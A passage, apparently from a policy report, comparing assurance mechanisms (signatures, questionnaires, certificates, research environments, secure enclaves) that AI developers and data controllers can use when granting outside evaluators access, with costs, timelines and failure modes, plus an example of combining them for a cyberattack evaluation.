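| Signature | That a named person made a specific promise | Almost nothing, unless the signer checks first | Minutes | The promise is false, or becomes false later |
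| Questionnaire | What the applicant says about each safeguard | Perhaps $3,500 to $10,000 for 300 questions | Days or weeks | Wrong answers, or right answers about the wrong system |
| Certificate | That an outsider assessed a defined part of the organisation | Tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a demanding standard | Months, often including three to twelve months of records | A narrow scope, a lenient assessor, or changes since the assessment |
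| Research environment | That the data stay on the controller's system and only approved results leave | High for the controller, which needs servers and people to check outputs | Slow to build, then a wait for each approval and output check | Missed disclosures, stolen accounts, and what users remember |
| Enclave | That a known program handles the data and the machine's operator can't read them | Under 5 percent extra computing on a suitable GPU, plus lawyers and code reviewers | Half an hour in the 2024 rehearsal, after set-up; longer with real secrets | Faulty code, hardware weaknesses, and revealing results |

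The applicant pays for most of the first three assurances, and the controller usually pays for a research environment. An enclave is cheap to rent, but its first use requires specialists on both sides, so enclaves make the most sense for tests that an evaluator will repeat on many models.

A controller can also combine these controls. In the five-person cyberattack evaluation, the engineer could retrain checkpoints on the developer's own machines, where she can change her program as often as she likes, and the team could save its most valuable test problems for a final run in an enclave. The developer would still need to know who the five people are and would still want them to sign a confidentiality agreement, but it could drop most of its questions about their laptops. Bloomfield and colleagues also combine several controls in their highest Biosecurity Data Levels. They point out that research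 environments already work at scale for health records but are unproven for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters. Many academic researchers also lack the hardware for enclaves, so requiring one could exclude them as effectively as requiring an expensive certificate.
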